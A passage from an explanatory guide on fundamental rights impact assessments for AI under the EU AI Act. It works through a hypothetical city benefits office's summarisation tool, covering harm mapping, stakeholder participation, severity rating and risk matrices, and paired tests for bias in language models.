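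However, the row leaves out freedom of expression and the area called justice, which includes the rights to an effective remedy and to good administration. FRA considers a remedy relevant to every AI system, and applicants who never learn that a summary was wrong have little chance of getting one. The Council of Europe says its table is illustrative and incomplete, but a busy office could easily treat it as a finished checklist. It is safer to go through all seventeen areas and strike out those that clearly do not apply. One expert FRA interviewed works similarly, starting from questions about 50 rights and excluding those irrelevant to the system's purpose and setting.

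After mapping, the city's list might include these entries:

- **Social protection:** A summary omits a disability, the file drops down the ranking, and the applicant receives the money two months late.
- **Equality:** The model condenses fluent applications well but garbles those by people writing in a second language, who then wait longer on average.
- **Privacy:** A summary puts a partner's psychiatric history in its first line, although it has no bearing on the benefit.
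- **Effective remedy:** A refusal letter does not mention the summary, so the applicant cannot point out the mistake in it.
- **Work:** Managers use the tool's logs to time case workers, who stop opening the full files.

The last entry comes from a question in the deployment list about the rights of the people who operate the system. These people are easy to overlook in an assessment focused on applicants.

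Each entry describes a chain of events and the people it would affect. This is more useful than an entry that says only "risk of discrimination", because the office can test whether the tool omits disabilities and measure how long second-language applicants wait.

Even a detailed list can miss people if it treats each group separately. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines FRIAs in light of intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages can combine. A deaf applicant who writes in a second language may get a worse summary than one would expect from the figures for either group. Listing harms person by person can also hide harms to a community. ENNHRI therefore wants FRIAs to cover collective and societal harms, which for the city might mean that people in one neighbourhood hear bad stories about the tool and stop applying.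 The later stages of HUDERIA ask about such cumulative effects, including those of several systems working in tandem. If the housing department bought the same tool, a family whose applications were badly summarised could end up at the bottom of two lists.

### Whether to use the system at all

In triage, the team decides what to do about its findings. If the impacts look insignificant or unlikely, it can stop, so the city doesn't have to run the full procedure on a tool like a spell-checker. If some look serious, it continues with the later stages. It can also conclude that the city should not use the system. The Council of Europe sets no threshold for these outcomes and leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the project team.

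There are two different grounds for rejecting a system. Its risks may outweigh its benefits, or its use may be incompatible with respect for human rights, in which case greater benefits would not save it. To help with the weighing, the Council of Europe provides six "zero questions". For the city office, they come down to the following:

1. Would an existing process solve the problem better, given the risk that AI adds? Sorting files by date and rent arrears might be enough.
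2. Will the system meet the office's needs? If the delays come from missing documents, faster reading will not help much.
3. Will the effects be fair across groups? The office does not yet know how well the tool handles second-language applications.
4. Are the available data good and representative enough? Past files may say little about people who gave up before applying.
5. Does the office have the staff and money to control the risks? Somebody has to check samples of summaries every week.
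6. How could people misuse the system, or use it for something else? Another department might want the rankings to look for fraud.

The answers to several of these questions are unknown, and HUDERIA has no rule for how many unanswered questions should stop a project. A cautious office would try to answer each one before it signs a contract.

The zero questions also come fairly late. By the time a team has scoped the system, gone through the risk factors and mapped the impacts, a manager may already have promised the savings to the city council. The people answering the questions may also have proposed the tool. In presenting their guide to FRIAs, ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights warn that an assessment has to inform the decision to deploy a system and not "merely justify" it afterwards. They also consider it dangerous to reduce the exercise to a checklist. Teams using HUDERIA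 can return to the zero questions, and decide to stop, once they have drawn up a mitigation plan and know which harms they cannot prevent.

### Bringing in the people affected

The team that fills in such a list usually consists of officials, lawyers and engineers, few of whom have recently applied for a benefit. HUDERIA's engagement process is meant to correct for this, and it has five steps:

1. The team identifies who could be affected, looking especially for people at disproportionate risk, people who are particularly vulnerable and people with little say over the system.
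2. It considers how its own background limits what it can see. The Council of Europe calls this "positionality reflection". A team of fluent writers with permanent jobs might notice that none of them has ever had to explain an illness on a form in a foreign language.
3. It sets objectives for the consultation.
4. It picks a method that suits the people it wants to reach. An online survey would be a poor way to find applicants who struggle with computers.
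5. It carries out the consultation and documents it.

The process is optional, and how much of it a team carries out should depend on the risks found earlier. When the Council of Europe published the current edition in April 2026, it had not yet produced the detailed questions and examples of methods for these steps.

Mantelero's *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the Act for neglecting participation, contrary to best practice in impact assessment. In *Proposing PaFRIA* (2026), Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues try to fill this gap with a participatory FRIA that follows Article 27. They revised it repeatedly with deployers, experts and affected end-users. Although these people had agreed to work on a participatory process, the revisions brought out six clusters of tensions, which the researchers turned into design principles.

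*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, a report by the Spanish consumer federation CECU that draws on interviews with ten experts, distinguishes five levels of participation: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. The city would inform applicants by sending them a letter about the tool, consult them by asking for comments, and empower them by letting them stop it. Amsterdam consulted its council of welfare recipients about a welfare algorithm, which shows that a permanent body can provide some of this participation. CECU wants participants to be involved from the design or procurement stage and to have enough power to halt a deployment.

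FRA's study offers a little evidence that outsiders notice different problems from the people who provide or use a system. None of the three people who provided or used AI in law enforcement mentioned privacy or data protection. But when FRA held a short discussion with six members of the public about one of the systems, which estimates whether a complaint to the police is false, some of them raised privacy. In a separate discussion, parents said a reading test might misjudge a child who stutters or speaks a dialect. These comparisons are rough, because the public took part in a different kind of conversation and providers have reasons not to volunteer problems with their own products.

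The other main evidence concerns discussion among professionals. Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the Dutch interior ministry, and the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024) reports on pilots at fifteen government bodies. Participants said that hearing legal, ethical and technical viewpoints together gave them new insights. They also found the process slow at times and some questions less relevant, and they struggled to get everyone they needed to take part. Some organisations that were eager to join could not tell whether their technology involved an algorithm or affected fundamental rights, so the report proposed a quick scan to check this first.

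Those pilots probably show FRAIA at its best. CECU notes that they had guided sessions and expert facilitators, and that the method can become superficial without facilitation. The reported benefit also came from mixing professions, which is easier than involving applicants but does not replace it. A lawyer can spot a missing right of appeal but may not know, as an applicant would, that people ashamed of their depression describe it as "tiredness", so a summary may drop it.

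Consulting applicants takes time and money. The office may need to hire interpreters, visit people at home and pay those who give up a day's work, and it has to explain the tool in plain language before anybody can usefully comment. CECU also warns of participation fatigue, which sets in when people keep giving their views and see no result. It recommends showing participants how their contributions changed the outcome, even where they have no formal power. If the office has already signed the contract and cannot change anything, asking applicants for ideas may do more harm than good.

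For the city's tool, a modest version would be worth doing. Twenty conversations with recent applicants, including disabled people and second-language speakers, could reveal problems that the office has not thought of. One person is enough to reveal a problem, so the twenty would not need to represent all 50,000 applicants, as a statistical sample must when the aim is to estimate how common a problem is.

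### Scenarios and lists written by language models

Many people find it easier to tell a story than to answer an abstract question such as "which rights could this affect?" In scenario writing, participants describe a possible future in which the technology is in use and something has gone wrong. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, used the method on a large scale to explore how generative AI could affect the news environment. They consider it impossible to predict events and stress that scenarios do not do so. Writers describe a broad range of plausible developments, which makes the method particularly suitable for finding new kinds of impact. Researchers had earlier used it to explore how deepfakes might affect the 2020 US presidential election.

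An applicant asked to write about the city's tool might describe a woman who mentions on page nine of her application that her son needs a refrigerator for his insulin. The summary leaves this out. Her electricity is cut off while the file waits, and when she phones, a case worker reads her the summary and says that nothing in her application is urgent. The story connects an omission, a delay and an official who trusts the summary, which an assessor working through separate questions might have recorded separately. It also shows a problem the office could address by letting applicants see and correct their summaries.

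A vivid scenario is easy to remember, and an assessor may come to think it likely even though its writer only had to make it plausible. People may also write few scenarios about dull harms, such as everyone waiting four days longer. Scenarios are therefore useful for adding entries to the list, but they are a poor basis for judging how likely each entry is.

Language models can produce examples of possible harms in minutes. *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), a scenario-based study of chatbots' impacts, cites AHA!, a method that supports impact assessments by generating examples of harms. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) cites ExploreGen, which uses language models to envision the uses and risks of AI technologies. Deployers might welcome such help. One in education told FRA that the EU could offer an AI service that interviews assessors, using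 the right questions, and analyses their answers.

The city could give a model its description of the tool and ask for fifty ways in which it might harm a disabled applicant. This costs almost nothing, and a model trained on many texts about discrimination and welfare law may well mention the right to social assistance, which the interviewees forgot. But the model will not have details such as the office's scanner cutting off the last line of handwritten pages unless someone supplies them. Its suggestions will probably lean towards harms that people have often written about. If the tool runs on the same model, both may also miss the same things.

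A long list also creates work, because somebody has to merge duplicates and discard the far-fetched entries, and may discard a serious one with them. The office would do best to write its own list first, because a team that starts with fifty fluent suggestions from a model may feel that the thinking has already been done. It can then use a model to look for gaps and take the combined list to applicants.

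Foresight exercises cover a much longer period. FRA's *Towards a stronger future for fundamental rights in Europe* (2026) introduces a report on changes that could shape fundamental rights by 2040 and a companion guide on including rights in such exercises. These could help a ministry planning to automate its benefits system over ten years, but 2040 is too distant to add much to the list for an office deciding about one tool for the next two years.

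### Harms that nobody has imagined

The main objection to listing the rights a system could violate is that a list can contain only what somebody thought of, and the most serious harms may be ones nobody anticipated. If this objection is right, a completed list could even be harmful, because it gives an office unwarranted confidence.

Assessors do not have to imagine every harm from scratch, because the rights are already written down. An assessor who cannot think of how a summary might go wrong can take the right to an effective remedy and ask what would have to happen for an applicant to lose it. Risk factors also help. When the office notes that its tool is hard to predict and that case workers have little time, it has identified a dangerous combination without knowing which error will occur first.

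FRA's interviews also suggest that most omissions have little to do with the limits of foresight. For example, it is easy to foresee that a benefits system could affect the right to benefits. One expert told FRA that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved an AI system, nobody seemed to have asked whether fundamental rights were being violated. The expert thought that people would probably have abandoned the plan if they had asked. This is one person's guess, but it is consistent with the other interviews. At present, organisations would gain more from looking up the obvious rights than from trying to imagine unusual failures.

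The objection still holds for new behaviour. Few assessors would have listed "a warmer tone makes the summaries less accurate" before researchers found that training models to sound warm increased their errors. More participants and better scenarios would probably not have helped, because the applicants had no more reason to suspect it than the engineers did. It is also hard to measure how much any of these methods misses, because researchers would have to compare lists written before launch with the harms that later occurred, and many of those harms never come to light.

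An entry can be useful even if the cause of the harm is unknown. The office could write, "An update changes the summaries in a way that nobody predicted, and disabled applicants lose out." It can prepare for this without knowing what the update will do. It can keep 200 old files with known disabilities, run them through the tool after every update, and switch off the ranking if the summaries leave out more of the disabilities than before.

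## Rating severity when the likelihood is unknown

A city office that lists possible harms thoroughly may have thirty of them and two people to deal with them. It needs to know which to tackle first, and whether any is bad enough to stop the project. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so most methods ask assessors to rate both. Before launch, the office can say quite a lot about how bad it would be for the tool to miss an eviction notice in an applicant's file, but very little about how often that will happen.

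### Severity and its parts

The Council of Europe divides severity into scale, scope and reversibility. Scale is how serious the harm is for those who suffer it. A month without money is worse for someone with no savings, so assessors should ask who would suffer most. Scope covers how many people the harm reaches and how long it lasts. Reversibility is how fully those people can return to their earlier situation, and how much effort that takes. If a family loses its flat because money arrived late, the office can still pay what it owes but cannot return the flat once somebody else has moved in.

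Assessors can measure scope as a share of all applicants or as a share of a particular group. If the tool mishandles the files of all 200 deaf applicants, it harms only 0.4% of the 50,000 people who apply, but every deaf person among them. The Council of Europe therefore asks what proportion of each vulnerable group a harm would affect.

The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights use the same three parts, but with the term "remediability" instead of reversibility. BSR, a consultancy, applied them to Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share information about child sexual abuse online. BSR rated the severity of each harm relative to the programme's other harms and estimated likelihood over the next five years. It acknowledged that its ratings were "reliant on professional judgment, rather than precise calculations".

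### Mantelero's method

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, developed a method that several authorities now use. He helped lead the Catalan data protection authority's project that turned the method into a practical tool. According to Ara's *The Catalan model that should prevent AI from violating your rights*, the Basque Country, Croatia, Malta and Brazil have adopted the Catalan model. Mantelero also wrote the European Commission's May 2026 note on FRIAs, which advises researchers applying for EU funding. The note is not official EU guidance and is separate from the draft template for Article 27.

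Both versions rate each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. As Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, explains, the Commission's note bases each rating on the chance of harm, the number of people exposed to it, its seriousness and the difficulty of repairing it. The Catalan tool, which Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, set out in full, defines the levels roughly as follows:

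| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely or very unlikely | Few or very few people | Minor | No real difficulty, such as time spent correcting information |
| Medium | May occur | Some people | Significant | Some difficulty, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
| High | Likely | Most people | Serious | Serious difficulty, such as financial loss or worse health |
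| Very high | Very likely | Almost everyone | Serious or even irreversible | Impossible to overcome, such as lasting illness or death |

Exposure refers to the people on whom the organisation uses the system, not to the whole population. Assessors combine probability and exposure into likelihood, and gravity and effort into severity. They then combine likelihood and severity into the overall impact on that right. Each step uses a risk matrix, a grid with one rating along the top and the other down the side, in which the colour of the cell shows the result.

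The Council of Europe treats a harm that reaches more people as more severe, whereas Mantelero treats it as more likely. An office that rates only severity because it doesn't know the likelihood would therefore ignore the number of victims if it used the Catalan tables, and could rank harms differently than it would under the Council's method.

An assessor who can't decide can always choose three on a five-point scale, but a four-level scale has no middle option. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, Mantelero calls the approach descriptive, not mathematical.

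Four entries for the city office might look like this. To keep the example simple, the office combines two ratings by taking the higher, instead of using the tool's coloured cells.

| Right and harm | Likelihood (probability, exposure) | Severity (gravity, effort) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy: a summary opens with a partner's psychiatric history | Medium (medium, low) | Medium (medium, medium) | Medium |
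| Social assistance: a summary omits a disability and the money comes two months late | Medium (medium, medium) | Very high (very high, high) | Very high |
| Equality: people writing in a second language wait longer | Medium (medium, medium) | Medium (medium, medium) | Medium |
| Work: managers use the tool's logs to time case workers | Low (low, low) | Low (low, low) | Low |

The office rates the gravity of omitting the disability as very high because the family could lose its home while the file waits. It rates the effort as high because, even with back payments, the family would have to find a new flat and a deposit. It rates the probability as medium, based on little more than the knowledge that language models sometimes leave things out. The rule of taking the higher rating is crude, since a trivial harm almost certain to happen would also be rated very high, but it stops a guess about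 likelihood from lowering the rating of a grave harm.

The office then chooses safeguards and rates every right again. Suppose it adds boxes for disability and threatened eviction to the application form, and a simple program, not the language model, moves any file with a ticked box to the top. It also promises emergency payments within three days. The likelihood falls to low. Severity falls only to high, because some people will not tick the box, and they could still suffer badly before anybody notices. The overall rating is now high, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, the office chooses better safeguards and repeats the rating.

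The second rating is especially open to wishful thinking. A case worker who is supposed to check every summary but has four minutes per file may check none, so the requirement alone doesn't justify moving from medium to low. Until the office has tested a safeguard, it usually knows as little about how well the safeguard works as about how often the tool fails. It should give less credit to safeguards that depend on busy people paying attention than to those that work automatically.

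Mantelero and colleagues tried the tool on real systems in education, staff management, cancer imaging and care for older people. Experienced staff could finish a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each, which is good evidence that the method doesn't take too much staff time. The trials are weaker evidence that the ratings were right, because checking that would require following the systems after launch. The method's designers also took part in the trials, and every case included a discussion with an expert in FRIAs, which a small town may not be able to get.

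### Why averaging hides the worst harm

If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the city's four ratings are 2, 4, 2 and 1, which average 2.25. A manager who sees only that average will think the tool poses a medium risk, even though it may cause a family to lose its home.

Averaging also rewards the wrong behaviour. If the office reduces the privacy and equality risks from 2 to 1, the average falls to 1.75. If it instead reduces the grave risk from 4 to 3, the average falls only to 2. Without reducing any risk, the office could lower the average to about 1.6 by adding four rights that the tool hardly touches, each rated 1. The numbers also only rank the levels of risk. An average assumes that the step from low to medium is the same size as the step from high to very high, and nothing shows that it is.

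Mantelero and colleagues also give a legal reason. Each right has to be considered on its own, and a mild effect on one does not compensate for a severe effect on another. A system with a small impact on data protection and a large one on freedom of expression does not have a medium impact on rights. Assessors need to weigh conflicting rights against each other, but only after rating each one. In one Catalan case, assessors of a platform that analyses how students learn accepted some loss of privacy because of the benefits for education. Mantelero had already argued against compensation between rights in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, where he criticised scoring models from Canada, the Netherlands and the Alan Turing Institute.

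Averaging can also occur within a single right. FRIAct, a rival method published by the law journal MediaLaws (2025), scores each right on severity and probability. In its published matrix for a system called LoanLens, human dignity gets 10 for the intensity of the harm and 2 for the effort needed to repair it, which average to a severity of 6. With a likelihood of 1, the final score is 6%. A harm that is unlikely and easy to repair may deserve less attention, but someone who sees only "6%" can't tell that its intensity was rated 10. All nine rights in the pre-deployment matrix have a likelihood of 1, so the low scores depend on the number that assessors are least able to know at that stage.

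### What risk matrices get wrong

A risk matrix has faults even when it doesn't average across rights. The best-known critique, Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

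The city could have this problem with two harms that delay payments. Suppose it rates a harm's likelihood as high if the harm affects 10% to 50% of applicants and medium if it affects 1% to 10%. It rates a delay of 30 to 90 days as high severity.

| Harm | Applicants affected | Extra wait | Matrix position | Total delay per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the tool misreads handwritten forms | 11% (5,500) | 31 days | High likelihood, high severity | 170,500 days |
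| B: the tool overlooks attached medical letters | 9% (4,500) | 85 days | Medium likelihood, high severity | 382,500 days |

Harm B causes more than twice as much total delay, and each person it affects waits almost three times as long. Harm A still sits in the higher cell, because its 11% falls just above a boundary and harm B's 9% just below it, while the matrix puts 31 and 85 days at the same level. Unless both cells have the same colour, the office will deal with the wrong problem first. More levels would make such errors smaller but would not eliminate them.

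Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than picking at random, when common hazards are mild and rare ones are grave. The harms from the city's tool may well follow this pattern, with many clumsy summaries and a few disastrous ones.

People who use risk matrices for physical dangers tend to make modest claims for them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for screening, to decide which issues to treat first or set aside for now. It accepts a single matrix for different kinds of loss if users can express them all in common terms, such as money. Losses of privacy and of social assistance have no common unit, which is another reason to rate them separately. NIFC, the body that coordinates firefighting across the United States, treats the list a matrix produces as a guide to relative priority and "not as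 an absolute order to follow".

Assessors may also disagree about how severe a harm is. The Open Group, an industry consortium, complains that in information security, one analyst's "high risk" means something entirely different to another. That is an observation from practice, and there is little measured evidence of how much assessors of fundamental rights disagree, but an older example from intelligence work suggests that they could differ widely. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that he and his colleagues had all agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When he asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

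The Catalan definition of medium probability, "may occur", is just as open to interpretation. The effort scale is better because it gives examples, but careful assessors can still disagree about how to apply it. The city rated the effort of overcoming the privacy harm as medium, since the partner would mostly suffer stress. A second assessor could rate it very high because the disclosure of a diagnosis cannot be undone. Under the office's rule, that change alone would raise the whole entry from medium to very high.

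Digital.govt.nz's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* advises organisations to define their categories, because words such as "high" do not give people enough information to rate accurately. The city could define very high gravity as losing a home or going without food or medicine. It could also have two people rate the list separately and then compare their ratings. Where they differ, they will often find that they were imagining different events.

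### Deciding without a likelihood

If the office has no basis at all for estimating likelihood, it can put severity first. The UN Guiding Principles tell companies that cannot address every harm at once to start with those that are most severe or that would become impossible to remedy if the response came late. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Impact prevention, mitigation and remediation* adds that companies must still address all the others. Götzmann's *Human Rights Impact Assessment of Business Activities* lists addressing impacts according to severity as one of five criteria for a good assessment.

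An office can rate the severity of a harm before it knows anything about the model, because severity depends on the law and on people's lives. Ranking harms by severity alone also prevents a provider from moving a grave harm down the list by claiming that it will hardly ever happen. However, an inventive team can think of a way for almost any system to cause a death. For example, a badly timed refusal might drive somebody to suicide, but a letter typed by hand might do the same. If assessors ignore likelihood completely, every list will have the same harms at the top. They need at least a plausibility test, such as whether each step in the story has happened somewhere before. Severity also determines only what to do first, so the office may still not know whether to buy the tool.

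The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, goes further. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this principle, the city would treat an unknown likelihood as high until somebody shows otherwise. Uncertainty would then count against the people who want to use the system, who are best placed to reduce it, instead of against applicants. The provider would also have a reason to run tests.

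However, holding back the tool can also harm people. If applicants already wait ten weeks because the office can't keep up, some of them may lose their homes this winter even without AI. A precautionary rule based only on the new tool's risks doesn't account for that harm. Such a rule works best where the existing process is tolerable or the safeguard takes little money or effort. The tick boxes on the form take little of either and would be worth having even if the tool rarely omitted a disability.

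Another option is to give a range. The office might guess that the tool will drop a decisive fact from between one summary in 1,000 and one in 20. With 50,000 applications a year, that means between 50 and 2,500 people. If even 50 would be too many, the office knows it has to change the plan without needing a better estimate. If it could cope with 2,500, for instance because a second check catches the errors in time, it can go ahead. If it could cope with 50 but not with 2,500, it needs to narrow the range by testing the tool.

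A range represents uncertainty more honestly than a single number, but it is still a guess. People who are unsure tend to choose ranges that are too narrow, and a manager in a hurry will read "50 to 2,500" as "about 1,000". A range can also be so wide that it rules nothing out, though it then at least shows that a single word in the likelihood column would have been misleading.

Finally, the office can refuse to deploy the system until it has evidence. CECU (2025) recommends that every assessment leave this option open. Refusing protects applicants from all the new harms, and the office still has bargaining power over the provider at that point.

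Some evidence appears only once a tool is in use, so an office that insists on certainty first will never adopt the tool. An office that refuses a tool should therefore say what would make it reconsider. For example, the provider could run the tool on 500 old files in which the disabilities are already known and show how many disabilities the summaries left out. This is a reasonable demand when the possible harm is grave and hard to reverse, such as losing a home. It would be excessive for a clumsy sentence that a case worker can correct in a minute, and the office could start using the tool and fix such errors as they come up.

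### Whether rights can be scored at all

Some lawyers object to rating the severity of harms to rights at all. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes two traditions that EU digital law combines. Under a rights-based approach, somebody either respects a right or violates it. Under a risk-based approach, people anticipate unwanted events and measure their likelihood and severity. Some business scholars believe anything can be quantified, while many human rights scholars are reluctant to quantify rights at all. The paper also cites van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit, who warned that merging risks and rights in data protection law could change the meaning of both unpredictably.

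Critics worry that scoring lets an organisation treat a legal limit as something it can trade off. Suppose the city decides not to mention the AI summary in its refusal letters, and an assessor rates the impact on the right to an effective remedy as medium. The office adds a page about the tool to its website, the rating falls to low, and nobody looks at the issue again. The matrix has led the office to assess how much the omission matters instead of whether it is allowed. If applicants are legally entitled to know about the summary, leaving it out of the letters is unlawful even if only one person a year would have used the information.

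Defenders reply that the ratings were never meant to settle what is lawful. In Mantelero's method, a balancing test comes after the ratings, and legal requirements can affect whether a risk is acceptable. Organisations use the ratings to decide where to spend limited time and money. Every organisation has to make that choice, and one that does not make it openly will probably start with the risks its managers find most embarrassing. Legal proportionality tests also weigh how serious an interference is, and researchers have studied the sums that the European Court of Human Rights awards for non-financial damage as a way of measuring violations.

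Malgieri and Santos take a position between the two. They start from rights but want to measure interferences, which they see as a spectrum from ordinary social contact to violation. They think looking only at harm or damage is too narrow. If a case worker reads an irrelevant diagnosis and never acts on it, the applicant may suffer no damage, but the office has still interfered with her privacy.

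Malgieri and Santos also criticise existing methods for relying on words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", which are vague or circular. The Catalan table is open to this objection, since it defines high gravity as serious prejudice to somebody's rights and very high gravity as serious or even irreversible prejudice. Mantelero relies on experts to give such terms meaning. Malgieri and Santos accept that experts are necessary, but say that the experts lack solid, detailed guidance.

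They propose instead to assess severity on several parameters, from objective and subjective viewpoints, for individuals, groups and society. For the city's tool, these might include the number of weeks lost, how humiliating applicants find it to correct a false summary, whether second-language speakers wait longer as a group, and whether people stop applying. Such measures are easier to debate than a rating of "high" gravity, but somebody still has to judge how many weeks of delay are as bad as a humiliation.

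The office cannot use a spectrum of severity to determine where violations begin, however accurately it measures severity, because a severe interference can be lawful and a slight one can be a violation.

Assessors can avoid scores by working with reasons instead. Ferrigno and colleagues ask separately whether a use would breach a legal obligation and whether it would set back a right, which a single rating blurs together. They assess both by argument, and a conclusion stands until a stronger reason defeats it. For example, new data on bias might defeat the case for police facial recognition. This approach fits legal practice better than a matrix does, but it does not tell officials with limited time which of many problems to fix first.

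The defenders are right that an office can both rank risks and check legality, provided it does both. The forms don't always encourage this. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the Catalan data protection and fundamental rights assessments. Its section on necessity and proportionality belongs to the data protection part and concerns data processing. The fundamental rights part consists of a questionnaire and the risk matrices. The questionnaire asks about relevant laws and court decisions, but the final table has columns only for the remaining likelihood, severity and overall impact. The city could add a column headed "Would this be lawful even if the tool worked perfectly?" and have a lawyer fill it in before anyone rates a likelihood.

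## Testing a system before release

Tests, such as running the city office's tool on old files, can replace some of the guesses in an assessment with evidence. But nobody can test a right directly, so testers have to choose a behaviour that stands for the right, a way to count that behaviour, and a limit beyond which the system fails the test.

### From a right to a measurement

Suppose the office wants to know whether its tool treats women and men equally. It could turn this question into a test in four steps, each of which loses part of what the law protects. It would choose a harm (women wait longer), then an output (the urgency rank), then a measure (the average difference in rank between files that are identical except for the applicant's sex), and finally a pass mark, such as a difference of ten places in a batch of 1,000.

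| Right | What testers could measure | What the measurement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Difference in rank when only the applicant's sex changes | Whether a difference has a lawful justification, and what the case worker does with the rank |
| Social assistance | Share of summaries that omit a disability stated in the file | Whether the omission delays or reduces a payment |
| Privacy | Share of summaries that mention a relative's irrelevant diagnosis | Whether the office needed to process the file this way at all |
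| Effective remedy | Share of statements in a summary that point to the right page of the file | Whether applicants learn that the summary exists and can contest it |

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) describes a test close to what the city office would need. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London local authority, swapped the person's gender in a copy of each, and had language models summarise both versions. Summaries by Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, showed no significant gender differences, but those by Google's Gemma, from the same year, did. Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

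Rickman also used automatic tools that score how positive a text sounds. One tool gave different scores to otherwise identical notes about men and women, so Rickman discarded it. The other two rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. Councils allocate care by need, so a woman whose summary sounds cheerful may get less help. A team that looked only at the scores might have missed this risk and concluded that Gemma favoured women. Rickman didn't follow the cases to see whether any decision would have changed.

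### Paired tests

Rickman's study is a paired test, in which testers submit the same case twice and change only the person's group. If the outputs differ consistently, the change of group must be the reason. The method is older than AI. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how enforcers of US housing law send out buyers who have similar means but differ in, for example, race, to see whether estate agents recommend the same areas. It also cites a 2024 audit in which GPT-4 steered people towards different areas depending on their race.

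In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested for discrimination across a wide range of decisions. They had a language model write yes-or-no questions about fictional people and kept 70, including whether to grant welfare benefits or approve a mortgage. In every question, "yes" was the good outcome for the person. They then varied the person's age, gender and race, using nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which produced 9,450 versions of the questions.

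For each version, the researchers recorded the probability *p* that the model would answer "yes" and converted it to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its log-odds and those of a white man aged 60. A score of zero means no difference, and a score of +1 is equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The differences shrank greatly when the researchers told the model that discrimination was illegal.

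If a system gives only a yes or a no, the arithmetic is simpler. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite fictional candidates to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. The gap is

gap = (share of white-named candidates invited − share of Black-named candidates invited) × 100.

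Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model invites only the white-named candidate, and *c* the number in which it invites only the Black-named one. For GPT-3.5, from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the gap was 510 out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

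A model with no preference would produce a value above 3.84 in only about one test in 20. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and most favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

Other tests have found gaps in the opposite direction. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. Some of the models were old, and part of the gap was explained by wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". Still, a model that invites women slightly more often may also suggest paying them less, so testing one output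 does not show that the others are unbiased.

Adding realistic detail to a test can also change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet in a simple hiring test that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then kept the instruction but added details such as a company's name and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models now favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. Their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

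*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 8,373 real US mortgage applications. The study changed only the neighbourhood data in each application, from an area with many minority residents to a mostly white one with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models rejected the minority-area versions significantly more often. In the worst case, one model rejected 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic areas in New York and 34.0% of the white-area versions. The fourth model showed almost no gap in its decisions but tended to give more reasons for rejecting the minority-area versions, which could leave applicants with more to fix before they reapply. These were small open models, and the prompt stated the area's minority percentage, so we cannot infer from these figures how a leading model would behave in a real product.

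Test results also depend on the format of the question. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical costs or education. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked requests side by side. When they divided $10,000 among claimants, racial gaps were $36 if the requests differed only in the name and $121 if other details also varied, which made the exercise harder to recognise as a test.

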